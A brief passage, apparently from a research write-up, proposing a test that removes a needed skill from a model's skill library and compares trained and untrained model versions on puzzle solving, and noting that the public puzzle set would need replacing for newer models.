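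A removal test could use both versions of the model as solvers. Both would receive the same library with the needed skill removed, but only the trained version would know the strategy. The trained version's results would show whether ill-fitting skills make a solver abandon a method that works. The untrained version's results would show whether the system recognises the gap and stops before it wastes much effort. The puzzles have been public since September 2025, so tests of newer models would need a new set.
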